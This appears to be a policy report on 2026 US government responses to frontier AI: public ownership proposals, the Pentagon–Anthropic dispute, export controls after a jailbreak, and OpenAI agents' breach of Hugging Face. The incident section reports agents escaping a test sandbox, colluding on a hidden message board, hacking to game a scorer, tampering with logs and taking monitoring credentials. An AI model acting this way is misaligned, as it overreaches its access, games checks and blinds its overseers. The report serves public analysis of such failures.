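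Under Sanders's bill, the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm a seven-member commission, which would use the public's shares to block harmful decisions. An owner with that power could, in principle, end the race between American companies. In the race game from the first section, the two developers' payoffs total 6 if both slow, 4 if only one races, and 2 if both race. Someone who owns equal shares of both therefore wants both to slow, even though each developer does better by racing. An owner with only 5 percent of each would also want this but couldn't impose it.

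American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that government representatives on every company's board would share an agenda and lead competitors to coordinate. For this reason, American law already bars one person from being a director of two competing companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, though the forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. Supporters of a slowdown want the companies to coordinate, so a strict ban might defeat what would be their main reason for supporting public ownership.

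Voters who received a $1,000 annual dividend from the fund would also have a reason to oppose a pause, because it would probably reduce the companies' profits. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A small stake could be the worst arrangement for safety, because the government would profit from rapid AI development without gaining much power to slow it.

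David Sacks, the former Trump official who had dared the companies to slow down, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Lichtenberg also questions whether the companies' shares would be a good investment. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, although Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter.

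In an interview published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading labs but said he "might" take stakes in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He cited the money the government had made on its 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in the company.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argued for full public ownership, but only if the companies fail. They argued that AI models are expensive to train, lose their value within months, and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. If investors gave up on the two companies, the government could turn their research teams into national laboratories under Congress, and local or regional bodies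 could run the computers much as they run water or electricity utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

Schneier and Sanders want these laboratories to make their models open and to limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, instead of duplicating rivals' work. This is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's secret project. They would also cut pay to civil service levels and let unhappy employees leave, which would make the staffing problem worse. Waiting for the companies to collapse would make them much cheaper to buy. But the public would have no control if the companies kept succeeding, which is when a race to superintelligence is most dangerous.

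A government can influence a company's decisions without owning it. OpenBrain's committee gets its authority from a contract, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to pressure Anthropic with a threat, although the government held no shares in the company.

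## How Washington intervened by order in 2026

The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic grew out of a contract dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

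On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to lift the restrictions on Claude. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without them. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth allowed six months for another provider to take over.

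The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

The Pentagon issued two designations under separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts (Anthropic, 2026). On August 27 the US District Court for the Northern District of California held the first one unlawful. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. The court said the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon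 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. In late November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably grant one.

This dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits. It is still a bad sign for anyone counting on the government to support cautious developers, since Anthropic got into trouble for insisting on restrictions.

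### What the Defense Production Act could do

The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the law during the Korean War, and governments have since used it to expand aluminum and titanium production and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials could describe exactly what they wanted in those cases. jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer, points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that specifying what the government wants is much harder with AI. If a model's training leads it to refuse some military tasks, the government would need a retrained model that doesn't exist yet, and it is unclear whether the law can compel a company to make one.

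jhallard assumes that a determined government would eventually get its way, and imagines what would follow. Senior researchers leave, the rest work less hard, and investors start to worry about political risk. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. This is a thought experiment by someone who thinks these companies are fragile, so it may exaggerate. But it suggests that coercion could slow a developer by accident, even when officials want it to go faster.

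### From Mythos Preview to Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic shared a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with only a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that wider distribution was too risky. By June about 200 firms had access to Mythos through this program, Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Mythos Preview probably helped bring about the executive order that followed. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had spent the previous ten weeks working with the government as officials developed the order, so that work began in late April.

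The White House planned to sign an order on May 21 but postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the version Trump signed in private on June 2 cut the government's time to review a model from the 90 days originally proposed to 30.

Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to set up a voluntary system within 60 days. The main steps are:

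1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

This resembles Project Glasswing with the government added. The order also states that nothing in its section on model review authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short. The order sets no penalty for declining, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI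 Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect companies that decline might find it harder to win government contracts.

The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was badly misaligned or excellent at building its own successor would not count as a covered model unless it was also good enough at hacking.

The ban on licensing applied only to the section on model review, and another clause left agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

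### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Government officials had made clear to Anthropic that the release would be the first test of the new executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

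At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

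The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability. Administration officials believed the technique unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could write the same exploit code.

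Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But it named the models, and the government published no evidence that Fable had done anything those models couldn't. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing center had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the jailbreak seems to have been minor.

The two sides also disagreed about what happened in the hours before the letter. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and of not taking seriously the request to fix the problem. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

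The order covered only foreigners, but it shut the models down for everyone. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic would therefore have had to check each user's nationality as well as their location. It had no reliable way to do this in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

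### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a certain export. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

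After Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, its legal basis looked weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the restrictions to people from every country. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The bigger problem was whether Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner used Fable. Users send a prompt and get an answer, but they never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and would let someone run their own copy. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as outside these rules. The government could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers.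 But the Harvard Law Review points out that the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled person can work out the original code from it with enough effort.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to Commerce. He thinks the rules might cover answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack, because they define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That reading would support a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. He also notes that in January the House had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which it thought necessary because the rules had not traditionally covered such access.

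### How access returned

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and other executives negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The permission also covered their foreign employees (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online on July 1.

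By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to lend staff and computing power for testing, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in his letter, Lutnick noted an agreement to cooperate on protocols for future models and warned that Commerce could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments.

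Pre-release review was therefore still voluntary on paper, but Anthropic could no longer safely decline it.

OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. On June 26 it announced that, at the administration's request, it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, as a preview for partners the government had approved, with a wider release in the coming weeks. Sam Altman complained that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". But the government had just shown OpenAI that it was willing to impose a large penalty, and the company complied without a public order.

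### Slowing releases or slowing development

None of these powers was meant to control how fast companies develop AI:

| Power | What it can do | Main weakness | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept defense contracts | May not cover a model that doesn't exist yet | Could divert staff and computing power |
| Supply chain designation | Cut a company off from government business | Courts disagreed about Anthropic's case | Less revenue for one company |
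| Executive Order 14409 | Let the government test a model early | Companies can decline | None directly |
| Export controls | Require a license for foreign access immediately | Using a model may not be an export | Could shut out foreign researchers |

Export controls come closest to slowing development. Rozenshtein thinks they apply most clearly to a model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would hardly affect customers, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, possibly including some who are needed to fix the safety problem. Commerce's legal case is therefore stronger for the part of the order that disrupts research than for the part that keeps the model away from foreign hackers.

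The June order did not forbid Anthropic's American employees from using the suspended models to build the next one. If the main worry is recursive self-improvement, the government blocked the wrong thing. A longer suspension would have reduced Anthropic's revenue and could have spoiled its plans to go public, eventually leaving it with less money for computing power. But it would have slowed only Anthropic and helped its rivals.

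Officials could slow a developer more directly by restricting its chips or electricity. jhallard lists these among the ways the government might favor obedient companies, and expects redirecting chip orders to take months or years to have an effect. Slowing every leading developer equally this way would probably require a new law.

### The case for acting fast

Notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual way to write a regulation, takes time that officials may not have. If they think a jailbreak could give hostile governments a powerful hacking tool, every day of access matters, and they can't undo an attack afterward. Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the view in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026) that a sweeping suspension is the cautious choice because the government can stop the export first and judge the technical details later. If the government is wrong,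 it can restore access, as it did after 18 days.

The order also got results within three weeks. Anthropic blocked the reported technique and promised more government testing, and OpenAI agreed to a staged release, while bills that would require testing before release were still proposals. David Sacks, who described the order as a reluctant last resort, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Companies that call for regulation can expect little sympathy if they resist a government request to withdraw a model.

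### The case against

However, an article from CEPA argues that the suspension hurt the people defending computer systems against attacks and angered Europeans. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to become less dependent on American AI. If Europe responds by building its own frontier models, the order will have added competitors to the race.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases, because no company can yet prevent every jailbreak. If every model fails a test, officials can't use it to identify which models are dangerous, though some supporters of a slowdown might still welcome the halt in releases.

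The decision was hard to check because the letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. Just Security urged Commerce to publish what the threat was, what a company would have to do to remove it, and whether other models were likely to face similar restrictions. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of both a standard process for judging models and proportionate remedies for their problems. The government could have required a fix by a deadline, for example, but it had no established procedure for doing so.

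Critics also suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, since it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. In its August ruling, the court found that earlier penalties were meant to make an example of Anthropic. That ruling concerned different decisions, so it doesn't show that Commerce acted out of spite. But without published standards, outsiders can't tell whether the order was meant to protect safety or to punish the company.

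Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, criticizes the White House for ignoring its own ten-day-old review system and using "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Such orders are also easy to undo. A later president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI, and a court can strike down an export letter that goes beyond what the law allows.

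Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. It said the process should be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, and on June 30 it added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic had an interest in this position, since a large company with good lawyers would benefit from predictable rules. But Rozenshtein also concluded that Congress needed to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government wanted to switch models on and off.

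Congress could also let officials suspend a model immediately in an emergency, but require them to show the developer their evidence within days and defend the decision before an independent body. This would keep most of the speed that Loveless describes and make arbitrary orders harder to sustain.

### A review framework that the public could not read

The June 2 executive order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary review framework. On August 3 an official said the framework was final, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

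Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. The case for keeping the timetable and the rules for taking part secret seems weaker. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 9 that the companies that had read the framework were large and that open-source developers had mostly not seen it. A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House still had not published it.

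Later that month the White House obtained separate voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. These did not settle whether the government could stop a release against a company's wishes. Because the June 2 order had ruled out using the review framework to block a release, export controls remained the obvious tool for the next emergency.

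## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Most of the trouble came from a model that OpenAI had never meant to release, whereas the government's orders in June had concerned models that customers were already using.

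OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The label fits, so the events that followed are some evidence of how much change a warning shot produces.

### Who noticed, and what the damage was

The break-in peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected and contained it without help and reported it to law enforcement, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). When Hugging Face told the public on July 16, OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

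A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its models to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the episode publicly on July 21, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

OpenAI could have known much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not understand how significant this behavior was. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

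The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

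### What the investigators found

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their written reasoning.

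The investigators counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. The agents sent about 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a hacking test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had worked out within four hours how to cheat on any task in the test, but they expected the scorer to notice the cheating and fail them. They also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI adds that the attack gained them nothing, because its version of the scorer never made the check they were worried about.

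AI researchers use the term reward hacking for this kind of cheating, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. It has been a familiar nuisance for a decade. The concealment is more worrying because people who supervise AI agents rely on those logs. The cooperation between agents is also more worrying. One agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join.

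The difficulty of the tasks seems to have mattered a good deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also let some agents work on a problem far longer than its customers can. Agents that rarely gave up took bigger and bigger risks on tasks that may have had no solution.

OpenAI limited the investigation to July 7 to 13, which left out the missed warnings in May and most of the following week, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own network. The investigators write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* at the forum LessWrong complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry.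 The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

That criticism seems fair. After Three Mile Island the president appointed the investigators, but here OpenAI picked them and set the dates. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't explain why the company took so long to notice. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR had itself called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

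### A statement from inside the companies

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

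The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not say what the tools should be, what should trigger their use, or who should decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. The statement does not mention Hugging Face.

The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that the work had to be international and that a bad version could make things worse. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

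He also quotes a count from the first evening, which compares the signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures on July 28 | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

By the next day there were 1,224 signatures, nearly nine-tenths of the 1,386 reached by mid-September. The signatories are a small minority of each workforce, though they include a large share of the most senior researchers.

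Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement far too soft. He objected that it opens by saying only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", when some experts put the chance of destroying civilization above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, he wrote, someone would close it at once. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because it let people who disagree about how great the danger is, or whether to slow down now, all agree to prepare. Both have a point, but the vagueness means a government could grant the whole request and still never slow anything down.

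### What was already under way

Much of what followed the incident had started earlier. Axios traces the pressure for government action to April, when Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, and to June 4, when Anthropic published its work on recursive self-improvement and called for a coordinated way to pause. The bill that Congress members presented as a response to the incident also predated the news of it.

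| Development | Before OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 | What the incident added |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for a way to pause together | Anthropic made one on June 4 | Greater urgency, including from Sam Altman |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Its main worry, automated AI research, was already public | Probably more attention and more signatures |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The draft carries the date July 13 | A vivid example for its sponsors |
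| OpenAI's pause in training | None announced | The direct cause |
| Amodei's September plan for pacing | AI progress had already sped up | One of his two stated reasons |

*Pacing the Frontier* had more than a thousand signatures within a week of the disclosure, so its organizers may well have started work earlier. The incident probably did more to speed up existing efforts than to start new ones, though OpenAI's changes to its own research are the clearest exception.

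### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI shut down the research model that had led the attack and restricted access to it. The company also moved staff to security and safety work and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. Altman said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally". By August 26, OpenAI was slowly resuming some research but still had its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to check how the models behaved.

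OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning during any training or testing on tasks that involve using tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This resembles Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to let technical staff stop a training run, but OpenAI can restart the work without the agreement of an outside board, which the proposal would require.

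These pauses are a partial counterexample to the claim that no developer can slow down alone. OpenAI accepted delays, at what it calls significant cost, without any promise from its rivals. But it needed to fix a flaw that threatened its own systems, and the slowdown was limited, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major advance, soon after its August report.

Three days after that release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, and that racing ahead whatever the consequences seemed absurd given the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said two days later that he was leaving because OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build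 systems that may be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon objected to the race as a whole, so it is hard to attribute his resignation to the incident. The same is partly true of Pachocki's essay, since he had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. But the essay is unusual evidence, because the head of OpenAI's research publicly doubted that it could safely continue at full speed.

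A second restriction followed in September. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's alignment standards in testing. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes that explanation to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Something similar went wrong in July, and that incident may have made OpenAI less willing to tolerate such behavior. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so its decision delayed a release by some weeks and kept a model with known faults away from the public.

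### A bill that would probably have missed the incident

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face incident and the awkward use of export controls against Anthropic. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) makes the same connection.

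The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to be able to cut off users and shut down a model, and to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider and go to a federal appeals court, and the secretary would have to explain the order to Congress. The letter that Anthropic received in June included none of these protections.

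The bill has gaps, though, as a remedy for what happened at OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, and an unreleased model led it. A lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but that answer doesn't address the model being unreleased.

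Another difficulty is the revenue threshold, which covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exempt a new model, which earned nothing the year before. The secretary would have to update the definitions by regulation, and could perhaps close the gap that way.

The more fundamental problem was that OpenAI didn't know what was happening in its tests. Once it knew, it was able to stop them, and it told the public a day after finding out. A duty to monitor models under test would have addressed this problem more directly than an off switch or a reporting deadline that starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident. In the race game, a penalty of $20 million a day makes it more expensive to be caught but does little to increase the chance of being caught.

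In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress meets in January. His office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down, so public opposition was probably not the obstacle. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Rand Paul blocked a separate kill switch bill from John Kennedy that month, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026). Bolt approved of the decision.

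The administration's position was another obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation in mid-September. Even after the incident, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent evidently still considered China pulling ahead the greater danger. He said the United States could not pause because China would not, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

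The bill's prospects may improve in 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats. But Giella (2026) notes in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, though she thinks AI is one of the few subjects on which he might reconsider.

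### How serious was it?

Sceptics can argue that the incident was minor. Hugging Face contained it, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to test what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. On this view, the incident came from a badly supervised test and never put customers at much risk.

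Amodei replies that the damage stayed small because of the agents' limited abilities, not their intentions. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this guess. A simpler reply, which seems stronger, is that if the main danger is AI models building their successors, the models that matter most are the ones working inside the companies. OpenAI's safeguards there turned out to be weaker than those it gave its customers. The agents had also obtained credentials for a tool meant to help OpenAI catch intruders.

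OpenAI was responsible for the lapses in supervision, since it left its monitors off and did not follow up properly on what one of its teams saw in May. But in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Amodei calls these other incidents less severe and says every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. METR had already documented dozens of cases in which agents clearly violated what their developers or users wanted, across all the major AI companies.

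More cases came out during the autumn. By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 incidents involving its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. It had also emerged that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June. So there were signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack, but the attack was the first to become widely known, partly thanks to Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

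### Asking for rules and lobbying against them

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made a different objection. He wrote that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

One reply is that the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* do not direct the lobbying. Most are researchers, and their comments on the statement are personal. This defends the researchers but not OpenAI, which endorsed the statement and, according to Altman, helped shape its wording. OpenAI also told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, conceded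 that the company did not yet have such a policy and called this "the big issue".

A company could also sincerely want one national rule instead of fifty state rules. Lieu presented that choice to the industry in November, although he would reject a federal law that stopped states from passing stricter rules.

Still, the two positions place very different demands on OpenAI. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the government to prepare tools that it might use someday, which requires nothing of the company now. A state audit law would bind it as soon as the law took effect. A company that accepts restraint in principle but wants to put it off would be expected to endorse the statement and resist the audits. The race is a poor excuse for resisting them, because an audit law that covers every large developer would not put OpenAI behind its American rivals. OpenAI did agree to outside audits in the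 White House Accord that September, but only voluntarily. It would answer Bores much better by supporting a federal law that made them compulsory.

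## Proposed rules for pacing AI development

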